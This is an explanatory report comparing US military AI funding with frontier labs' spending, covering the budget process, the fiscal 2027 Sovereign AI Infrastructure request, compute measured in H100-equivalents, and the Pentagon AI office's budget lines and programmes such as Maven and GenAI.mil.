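# Military AI budgets compared with private spending on frontier AI: money, computing power and researchers

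## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Governments own the world's most destructive weapons, but a small number of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Do governments also have the means to train such systems, or do only private companies? The United States is the main test case because it has the world's largest defence budget and most of the leading AI developers. Answering the question means comparing a defence ministry's budget with company accounts, which record money in different ways and at different times.

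A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one once newer models overtake it. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise documents and analyse images, whereas the software that steers a drone does one job. A frontier lab is a company, or a unit within one, that develops frontier models. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI on the computing power that AI developers use, the five developers with the most capacity in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. None of them is a government body. Epoch AI also counts developers with fewer resources as frontier developers if their models are globally competitive, as the leading Chinese labs' models are.

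Building a frontier model takes money, compute and researchers. Compute is processing power. During training, thousands of specialised chips work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers design the model, choose the data and run experiments before the main training run. Money pays for compute and researchers, but a large budget does not guarantee either, because data centres take time to build and researchers choose their employers. Researchers are the hardest of the three to count because no accounting rule defines who counts as a researcher.

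### From a budget request to a payment

Money for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) passes through five stages: request, authorisation, appropriation, obligation and payment. The same programme can have a different figure at each stage. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

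The President starts the budget process by sending Congress a request, which by law is due on the first Monday in February. The fiscal 2027 request was late. The White House sent an outline on 3 April 2026, and the Pentagon followed with line-by-line detail on 21 April. The request is not binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes it as a set of proposals for Congress to consider.

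Authorisation comes through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defence policy and approves programmes but provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing by Congress's own non-partisan researchers, treats the act as a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will later fund, but no agency can sign a contract based on the act alone. A report that Congress has "passed the defence bill" may therefore refer to the NDAA rather than to a law that provides funding.

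The money comes from an appropriation, a law that gives an agency budget authority. The White House (2026) defines budget authority as legal authority to enter into financial obligations. Congress is supposed to pass twelve regular appropriations bills before 1 October. When it misses the date, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies go on committing money at roughly the previous year's rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says these resolutions can last from a day to a full fiscal year.

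The Pentagon now normally begins its fiscal year on stopgap funding. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, cites a GAO count showing that fiscal 2027 is the 38th year in 50 to start this way. Stopgaps matter for AI because they typically bar new programmes, including new computing programmes. GAO also examined Pentagon spending commitments from fiscal 2013 to 2023 and found that stopgaps of more than three months slowed commitments early in the year, most of all in the research and procurement accounts. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. As of 30 November, Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considered another stopgap the most likely outcome.

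An obligation is a legally binding commitment of appropriated money. The Pentagon incurs one when it signs a contract, places an order or awards a grant. This can happen well after the appropriation, because Congress makes some money available for several years. The Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with several hundred billion dollars of unexpired money it had not yet obligated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), and it drew on those balances during the 42-day government shutdown.

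The last stage is payment, which budget documents call an outlay. Some of each year's outlays pay for commitments made in earlier years, and GAO notes that an agency may keep paying these for five years after its authority to make new commitments expires. Suppose the Pentagon requests a data centre in April 2026. Congress might appropriate the money in early 2027, the contract might follow in 2028, and the last payment might go out in 2031. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 spending on the data centre could then be reported as the full price, if appropriations are counted, or as nothing, if payments are counted.

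### Yearly money and one-time money

Defence money also reaches the Pentagon by two legal routes. Discretionary funds come from the yearly appropriations bills, and mandatory funds from other laws. Despite the name, Congress is not obliged to provide the mandatory funds for defence. Lately these have come through reconciliation, a procedure that begins with a budget resolution instructing committees to change laws to match its totals. A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas ordinary bills often need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Republicans used the procedure to provide extra defence money in July 2025, and the administration asked for more in its fiscal 2027 request.

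In April 2026 Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said the department was using this route because the mandatory request covered items that needed a "one-time plus up" and because it gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. The 2025 law allowed five years. The Congressional Research Service notes that the armed services committees, rather than the appropriations committees, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, and that the 2025 law came without the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to a budget line. Outsiders therefore find it harder to trace a sum for AI from the law to a contract.

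One-time money is also less secure, because a stopgap continues yearly appropriations but not reconciliation funds. Hadley cites the F-15EX fighter, whose purchases in fiscal 2026 relied almost entirely on reconciliation money. Under the stopgap, the programme began fiscal 2027 with less than 5 percent of what officials had requested. The Pentagon also requested mandatory funding for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, its main AI computing programme, and as of September neither chamber had made meaningful progress on that part of the request.

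Congress can change how an item is funded. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, shows about a fifth of the administration's one-time request as yearly discretionary funding. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives authorisation totals that exclude the mandatory request. Two accurate figures for "the 2027 defence budget" can therefore differ because only one includes the one-time money.

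### What companies report

Companies divide their spending into capital expenditure (capex), which buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and running costs, such as salaries, electricity and rent. Accountants spread the cost of a capital asset over its useful life, so a chip bought this year reduces profits for several years.

Rented compute makes it hard to add up spending across firms. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and rents it to an AI lab for $3 billion a year. The $10 billion appears in the cloud company's capex and the $3 billion in the lab's running costs, but both sums pay for the same chips, so adding them counts the chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a lab can train frontier models with very little capex of its own.

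Even estimates of what the labs spend on rented computing power depend on accounting. Cloud companies run the labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the computing this takes and books all of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each lab's own accounting and estimates that this choice could change its compute figures by around 10 to 25 percent.

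The closest equivalent to capital expenditure in the Pentagon's budget is its spending on equipment and buildings, though no budget line matches exactly. Its payments for commercial cloud services are closer to what an AI lab pays to rent computing power. A company's announced investment plan resembles a budget request because the company can still change it, and a signed multi-year cloud contract resembles an obligation. Fiscal years also differ. The chipmaker Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026, eight months before the federal government's.

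### How to add up different chips

A count of computing capacity avoids some of these problems, because it does not depend on who paid or when. It needs a common unit, since the large fleets mix chips from Nvidia with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which run at very different speeds. The unit that Epoch AI uses is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. That chip has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. The conversion is:

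H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, with a rated peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, or 0.66 of an H100, so one million of them count as about 660,000. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

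The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, but real workloads run below the rated peak, by an amount that depends on memory and the connections between chips. It also measures only capacity. The number of operations that go into a particular model also depends on how many chips work on it and for how long.

Labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, so most published figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power that the company said it was using at the end of 2025 and the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, since the main power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote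 for investors. Errors in these estimates could explain a 25 percent difference between two organisations, but are very unlikely to explain a tenfold one.

### Three common errors

Comparisons of military and private AI spending often go wrong by setting a request against actual spending. The capex in a company's past accounts has already been spent, whereas a headline Pentagon figure is often a proposal. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported on 3 December that Todd Harrison, a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance that Congress approves the base budget requested for fiscal 2027 at "zero". The Pentagon's labels can add to the confusion. Its fiscal 2026 request included a large sum that Congress had enacted in July 2025 as fiscal 2025 money, so anyone who added that request to the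 enacted funds would have counted the sum twice.

A second error is to compare military spending on drones with private spending on data centres. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups AI with "autonomy" under one heading, and just over half of the money under that heading is for a drone programme. More than half of that programme is for logistics and defences against drones, including leased sites, shipping containers and interceptors, none of which are used to train models. Most of the rest of the heading is for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, which is much more comparable to private data centres. But it includes small containerised computers for use in the field as well as a central training facility, so only part of it would be comparable to what a frontier lab has.

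The third error inflates the private side instead, by counting all capex as spending on frontier AI. The large technology companies also build data centres to rank advertisements, run their other products and rent to outside customers. Much of Google's compute never reaches Google DeepMind because Google rents it out or uses it elsewhere in the business. Epoch AI excludes such uses from its estimates for the labs, though it concedes that frontier work can't always be separated clearly from a parent company's ordinary business. The overcount is large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and OpenAI, probably the biggest user of Nvidia chips among the AI developers, was using the equivalent of about an eighth of them.

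## How much money does the US military get for AI?

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for fiscal 2026 and $102.5 billion under a similar heading for fiscal 2027. More than half of each request was for drones. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the 2027 request. That request included $46 billion for AI computing, the part most like a frontier lab's spending, which had no clear route to becoming law.

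### The fiscal 2026 request and what Congress enacted

The fiscal 2026 request was the first to give AI and autonomy their own budget line, which totaled $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that, or 70 percent, was for aerial drones. Much drone spending pays for aircraft, and a drone that a pilot steers from the ground may need no AI. The remaining $4 billion or so also had to cover uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, so even less was for AI models or computing power.

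Congress finished the fiscal 2026 defence bill about four months into the fiscal year. The bill provided $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026), by the defence market research firm Forecast International, puts the Pentagon's annual funding at $858.9 billion, including military construction, which a separate bill funds. That total was $10.6 billion more than the Pentagon had requested.

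It is unclear how much of this was for AI. Lawmakers added $3.7 billion for early-stage research, and Forecast International lists AI among the fields that share the increase, along with materials, hypersonic propulsion, sensors and defences against drones. Congress also raised the Army's funding for a group of technologies that includes AI, cyber operations, electronic warfare and batteries. Neither increase has a separate figure for AI.

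The Pentagon could also draw on about $151 billion from the reconciliation law of July 2025. That law funds AI through separate provisions for particular uses and gives no total for AI. The Pentagon had published its yearly request a month earlier, assuming that reconciliation money would pay for some of its programmes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that the Pentagon had found $26.5 billion in discrepancies between the request and the law, which left programmes such as the Virginia-class submarine short of money. Congress covered part of the shortfall by adding $1.9 billion for the submarine to the yearly bill. A request that depends on a future reconciliation law is therefore a weak guide to what a programme will receive, and the main AI request for fiscal 2027 depends entirely on such a law.

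### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $102.5 billion for what it called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The whole sum was in the $350 billion mandatory request, the one-time money that Congress would have to provide through reconciliation. The Department of War divided it into four parts:

| Part | Request | Type of money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Research and development | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training and control software |
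| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Procurement, and operation and maintenance | AI computing, largely government-owned |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Research and development | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Research and development | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

About half of the increase over fiscal 2026 comes from Sovereign AI Infrastructure, a new programme. Most of the rest comes from drones.

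Within the drone programme, the money closest to AI development is the $4.5 billion (8 percent of the total) for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let drones work together. Another $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, and $4.3 billion would pay for people, exercises and upkeep. The Pentagon put all $53.6 billion in one research and development line under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Because that line also includes shipping containers and interceptors, it overstates spending on autonomy research.

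The Pentagon requested $46.0 billion for computing, nearly as much as the $47.0 billion it requested for munitions in the same package and more than twice the $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States. It argued that it had been wastefully buying graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, in scattered clusters as each need arose.

The department says the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is meant to accelerate "disruptive capabilities" but keeps the details classified, so the money could be for models, weapons or something else. The pace-setting projects apply AI to existing military work, and their $500 million is much less than either the drone or the computing request.

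### Why the press reported three different figures

News reports have put the cost of the Pentagon's AI computing plan at $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. All three figures come from the same request. The list of budget lines at the end of the Department of War's document shows how they fit together:

| Budget line | Type of money | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
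| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| **Total** | | **$46.0 billion** |

The largest line is the "AI Arsenal initiative" described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It would pay for secure data centres at several sites and for the first chips and supercomputers inside them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported the $4.2 billion line, which belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency, the operator of the Pentagon's shared networks. It is the only one of these budget lines with "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its title, so a reader searching the procurement tables for the programme's name could easily mistake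 the $4.2 billion for the programme's entire budget. Adding the $29.5 billion to the $46 billion would count it twice, since the larger figure already includes it.

The Pentagon has separately requested $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would take stakes in strategic industries and could invest in AI hardware. This request is not part of the $46 billion. DefenseScoop reported that the AI Arsenal money would help set up the fund, but the Pentagon lists the two under different headings, although they share a budget line.

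Procurement makes up $33.7 billion of the programme, or 73 percent, and is the part closest to companies' capital expenditure. The other $12.3 billion is in the account for running costs. The Pentagon normally pays for large buildings from a third account, military construction, but the mandatory request for the defence-wide agencies has only $407 million for construction, all of it for Golden Dome. The data centres would therefore have to be paid for from procurement.

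### The reconciliation package stalls

The request met resistance within weeks, mostly over how the administration wanted to fund it. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a yearly defence bill of $1.072 trillion. The bill would fund some technology programmes, including more than $7.5 billion for hypersonic weapons and their test sites, but it left the $350 billion to a separate reconciliation bill. MeriTalk reported that lawmakers expected to keep arguing about that. Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the committee also added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases. That could affect the computing programme if the Pentagon chose to build on its own land.

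*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported on 10 June that Senate appropriators already saw little prospect of another defence reconciliation bill. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the bill failed, the department would give up some of its most expensive weapons to afford cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That trade would protect funding for drones but not for data centres.

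On 24 June, the White House also asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, largely because of the war with Iran. The request included little for AI. Of the total, $67.1 billion was for defence, including $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operations. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the closest item to AI was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. Lackey argues for a dedicated AI software line in the budget, and works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and could benefit from one. The absence of such a line from the request is still informative, because the President had signed two orders that month telling the government to adopt AI faster.

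On 22 July the House adopted a budget resolution, the first step towards a reconciliation bill. AP's *House Republicans pass $95B budget to fund Iran war, Trump priorities* (2026) described the $95 billion plan as a long shot. It passed by two votes and included only $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the administration wanted (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, 2026). Senate Republicans put off their own version in August (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026) and did not vote on one before the November midterm elections.

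Those elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, after which a reconciliation bill that only Republicans support would have no chance. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum a minimum, but Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, had published four alternative budgets of between $1.05 trillion and $1.15 trillion each, compared with the administration's $1.5 trillion.

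Republican leaders in Congress also sounded doubtful that the package would pass. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was an "open question" whether the votes existed, according to CBS News. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He also said that any bill would have to shrink to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

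A smaller bill would probably include little money for AI computing. If Congress settled on the House's $60 billion, funding the full computing request would leave $14 billion for the war costs and munitions that lawmakers talk about most.

### What the Senate committee saved

The Senate Appropriations Committee was the last of the four main defence committees to act on the request, releasing its yearly defence bill in November. The bill moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into yearly funding, so that money would no longer depend on reconciliation. The largest item was $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts. The committee also lists $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for defences against drones.

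These items add up to about $61 billion, and none of them is AI computing. Even if the committee had put all of the remaining $8 billion or so into Sovereign AI Infrastructure, the programme would have received less than a fifth of what the Pentagon requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists areas in which the committee added money, including munitions, drones, missile defence, shipbuilding and readiness. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include AI computing, so the Senate's bill probably contains none of the requested computing money. Of the $102.5 billion request, only about $5 billion, for drones and defences against them, can be identified in the bill.

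The committee's total of $1,072.7 billion almost exactly matches the administration's request for yearly funding for the same activities. Within that total, the committee added about $92 billion for its priorities, so it must have cut a similar amount elsewhere. Adding money for computing would have required further cuts.

The committee also chose what to move on the principle that one-time money should not pay for continuing needs. It called the administration's plan to fund multiyear munitions contracts that way "at best, a contradiction in terms". AI computing is only partly a one-time expense. A government can buy a building and a first set of chips once, but it has to pay for electricity and staff every year and replace the chips as they age. The Pentagon requested the $12.3 billion in running costs as one-time money too, without showing how it would pay for later years.

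The Senate bill is still only a committee's proposal, and the two chambers would have to agree on a common text before it could become law. The current stopgap funding is unlikely to help a new programme, and Defence Blog found no funding for Sovereign AI Infrastructure in fiscal 2025 or 2026. So as of 5 December 2026, the programme behind the $46 billion headline had received no appropriation.

### How quickly the Pentagon commits one-time money

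Even if Congress passed a reconciliation bill, the chips it funded would not reach data centres quickly. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had obligated "a mere 50 percent" of the law's money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That would leave about $75 billion of the roughly $151 billion total unobligated.

The committee says this is slower than for ordinary appropriations. It has an interest in saying so, because it writes the yearly bills but not the defence part of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 law also gave the Pentagon until 30 September 2029 to commit the money, flexibility the department wanted, so committing half in the first year is not a failure by those terms. But not all of the delay was deliberate. Forecast International noted that when lawmakers wrote the fiscal 2026 bill, they were still asking the Pentagon how it would spend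 billions of dollars of the reconciliation money.

If Congress passed the full $46 billion in December 2026 and the Pentagon committed it at the same pace as the money in the 2025 law, about $23 billion would be under contract by the end of 2027. Construction and delivery would come later. The pace could be faster for computing than for the 2025 law as a whole, because a few very large chip orders could commit a lot of money at once. It could also be slower, because secure data centres need sites, power and security approval first.

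### Why there is no official total

The United States publishes no official figure for its total military spending on AI, partly because Congress appropriates money by service and purpose rather than by technology. The Senate's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), starts with $56.1 billion for Army pay and benefits and $42.9 billion for the Navy's. No single account covers AI, so anyone estimating the total has to decide which programmes count and how much of each to include.

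AI spending is difficult to isolate when AI is one component of a weapon. Software that helps a missile recognise its target is part of the missile's price, and the budget may not show it separately. The Pentagon's budget headings can also be incomplete. In the fiscal 2027 mandatory request, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" excludes a $50 million uncrewed ship, which is under maritime programmes, and the autonomous munitions that the department lists with its missiles.

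Ordinary software purchases are even harder to find. Lackey explains that military commands buy most of their AI tools from operation and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The Pentagon has a dedicated appropriation for software, but only as a limited pilot. A command that subscribes to an AI planning tool may therefore record the cost alongside many other services. Relying on these accounts also makes AI funding less secure. When the war with Iran drained them in 2026, AI software had to compete with flight hours and exercises for the remaining money.

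Another part of the spending is classified, including some in programmes without AI in their names. The yearly defence bill also funds the intelligence agencies. In the fiscal 2026 bill, Congress cut $4.2 billion from one classified Air Force research line that passes money to agencies outside the service. That cut, which is unrelated to the computing request of the same size, made it hard for Forecast International to tell how the Air Force's total research budget had changed. The AI spending inside such a line is even harder for an outside analyst to find.

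The Pentagon's own accounts do not supply the missing figures for AI spending. The department failed its ninth audit in November 2026, Newsroom America reported, and hopes to pass one in 2028.

In the absence of an official figure, the answer depends on the definition. The fiscal 2027 mandatory request alone supports totals that differ by a factor of about 200:

| What counts as military AI | Fiscal 2027 mandatory request |
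|---|---|
| Pace-setting projects only | $0.5 billion |
| Pace-setting projects and the classified AI programme | $2.9 billion |
| AI computing only | $46.0 billion |
| Everything with AI in its name | $48.9 billion |
| The same, plus software that lets drones work together | $53.4 billion |
| The whole technology and autonomy heading | $102.5 billion |

For fiscal 2026, the equivalent range is from some part of $4 billion without drones to $13.4 billion with them. Spending can also be counted by supplier. Lackey cites an estimate that the privately funded defence technology sector receives less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, but that share includes companies that do not make AI and excludes the AI that large traditional contractors build into their weapons.

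The fiscal 2027 request for AI could exceed even $102.5 billion, because that figure excludes AI spending in the yearly budget, including the research agencies' projects and the funds of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

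## What does the Pentagon's AI office spend, and what does it buy?

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, is responsible for speeding up the US military's use of data and AI. The research programmes it leads received about $0.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.6 billion in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $4.1 billion for them for fiscal 2027. Most of the 2027 money would pay for software licences, data platforms and shared tools. The office gets its frontier models from private companies and adapts them for military use. None of the programmes described in its published budget trains a large general-purpose model.

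### From four organisations to one

The office grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under its chief information officer. The center coordinated military AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and worked on problems such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to create a successor that would report directly to the deputy secretary.

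The new office, the CDAO, was formed in 2022. By its own account, it combined four organisations: the center; the Defense Digital Service, which builds software quickly and responds to technical crises; the office of the chief data officer; and Advana, a data platform from the office of the comptroller, who manages the Pentagon's finances.

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg argued in a memo that this would connect AI research more closely with its use in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the center, as saying that such a move signals to the force that AI is not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command,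 disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the office could now move faster, partly because it no longer had to run its own business office.

The CDAO's funding has grown since the move, so Shanahan's warning has not come true in financial terms, but the office's authority is harder to measure. Congress has worried about this kind of arrangement before. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2024, it required the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the defence secretary, after senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the research under secretary limited the unit's influence.

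The CDAO has also closed its technology directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk. An official said the effect would be minimal because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

### The budget, line by line

The Pentagon's budget tables give no total for the CDAO. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the list of every research and development line, puts its programmes under the Office of the Secretary of Defense along with many others. Adding up the six lines that belong to the CDAO gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

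| Budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted and planned | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint command and control, including the Maven Smart System | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| Alpha-1 (shared AI tools and commercial models) | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities (data platforms) | none | 387.2 | 481.8 |
| Three lines with the office's name in the title | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
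| **Total** | **811.3** | **1,615.8** | **4,072.7** |

These figures measure authority to commit money, not payments. Small differences in the totals come from rounding. The 2026 column includes $530 million from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the 2027 column includes $500 million that would need another reconciliation law. That $500 million is probably for the pace-setting projects, since the amount matches theirs and the CDAO leads them.

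The other $3.6 billion requested for 2027 is yearly funding, so the CDAO depends much less on reconciliation than the Pentagon's $46 billion computing programme does. But Congress has not passed the yearly bill either. If the current stopgap holds these budget lines to last year's rate, their yearly funding will be about $1.1 billion, a little over a quarter of the full request.

The table covers only research and development accounts, so it leaves out the office's spending from operating accounts and the armed services' own spending on AI. It also leaves out the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request for data centres and chips, which is about seven times the total for all six CDAO lines. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) list that initiative under the CDAO's parent office, that of the under secretary for research and engineering.

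The three lines that carry the office's name fell by 96 percent in fiscal 2026, but the Pentagon moved much of the work to other budget lines. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*, a summary by a company that tracks federal budgets, describes the line of that name as a new one that consolidates earlier efforts.

A figure published in the press has a similar problem. Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, put the CDAO's budget for fiscal 2025 at $139.9 million. The activities the article describes closely match a single project, AI/ML Scaffolding, which developed testing methods and model designs for other parts of the military. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* shows that this project was only part of a budget line for which the Pentagon requested $371.8 million that year. The six lines together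 came to almost six times Martin's figure.

### The Maven Smart System

The largest purchase in the 2027 request is access to the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines thousands of streams of data, such as weather and troop locations, so that commanders can plan and direct operations from one place. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to extend access to more of the military. That is over a third of the CDAO's request.

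Maven belongs to a programme called Mission Command Applications, which accounts for most of the increase in the CDAO's budget. The Pentagon planned to spend just over $103 million on the programme in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026, and requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027. It expects to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. The money also pays for cloud computing, for engineers who connect new sources of data, and for other companies to build applications that run on Maven. Another $60 million would fund a browser-based command centre for troops with poor connections.

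Officials attribute the jump to Feinberg's decision in March 2026 to make Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans. Until then the military had treated it as a product it was deploying quickly and in pieces.

Palantir's contract has grown more slowly than the budget request. The Pentagon signed a five-year agreement worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The 2027 request for Maven alone exceeds that ceiling. If Congress approved the full amount, the Pentagon would have to raise the ceiling again, use another contract or spend part of the money with other suppliers.

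### Data platforms and shared tools

Advana was the Pentagon's main platform for collecting records and putting them into a form that AI software can use to answer questions about, for example, spare parts or personnel. The government owns it and contractors operate it. It began as a tool for the comptroller's office but gained so many users and applications that its growth caused problems, according to Federal News Network.

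In January 2026 the Pentagon split Advana into three programmes: the War Data Platform, which holds data for the whole department; a programme that provides applications that run on it; and one for financial management. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) required the comptroller to name a manager for the financial programme within 30 days. It also required the comptroller and the CDAO to add quickly to their engineers by taking in any technical staff the Navy could lend.

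The data platforms line also pays for data scientists who build analyses for military commands, and for SUNet, a network for unclassified work outside the Pentagon's main network. All of this is much closer to the data work a large company does before it can use AI than to what a frontier lab does.

Alpha-1 is closer to AI development. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, which summarises the fiscal 2026 plans, describes spending on labelled data, simulated data, testing tools and the computing power to run models. Part of the money supports the AI Theater Cloud, which lets US and allied forces share data and AI tools. The cloud includes a system that supports operations in Ukraine and a classified one for AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

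### Does the office train its own models?

The CDAO does train some models. Its projects for fiscal 2025 included retraining machine learning models with new data and checking whether changes in the data were making them less accurate. Alpha-1 collects labelled images for computer vision, the kind of AI that identifies objects in pictures or video. These models do narrow tasks, and the military can train them on images and sensor data that companies lack.

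The CDAO relies on private companies for general-purpose models, and describes its approach as using advanced private sector AI and adapting it for defence. The adaptation includes security approval, connections to military data and tests of how a model behaves. Under Alpha-1, the office runs the Frontier AI initiative, which tries out commercial generative models (those that produce text, images or code) with military commands and helps the whole department buy them. According to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, the office's responsible AI division has supported a programme that probes frontier models for weaknesses.

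GenAI.mil, which the CDAO launched in 2025, is the most visible result. It gives military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial models on systems approved for sensitive information. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and the CDAO now also lists xAI's Grok. The office has counted 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts, or only about 40 prompts per user, so many people have probably tried the service without making it part of their daily work.

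The office's Agent Network project puts AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, into command systems such as Maven. Its Enterprise Agents project uses them for office work. A better commercial model could improve both projects without the Pentagon paying to develop it.

Classified programmes could include model training that does not appear in the public budget. But the CDAO's own programmes are mostly unclassified, and their stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI.

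### The 2025 agreements with frontier labs

In July 2025 the CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes for military use. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each agreement, or $800 million in total. The companies receive money only as the Pentagon obligates it, so actual spending could be well below those limits.

The Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million under its agreement with OpenAI, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to its June 2025 contract notice. The work was due to finish in July 2026.

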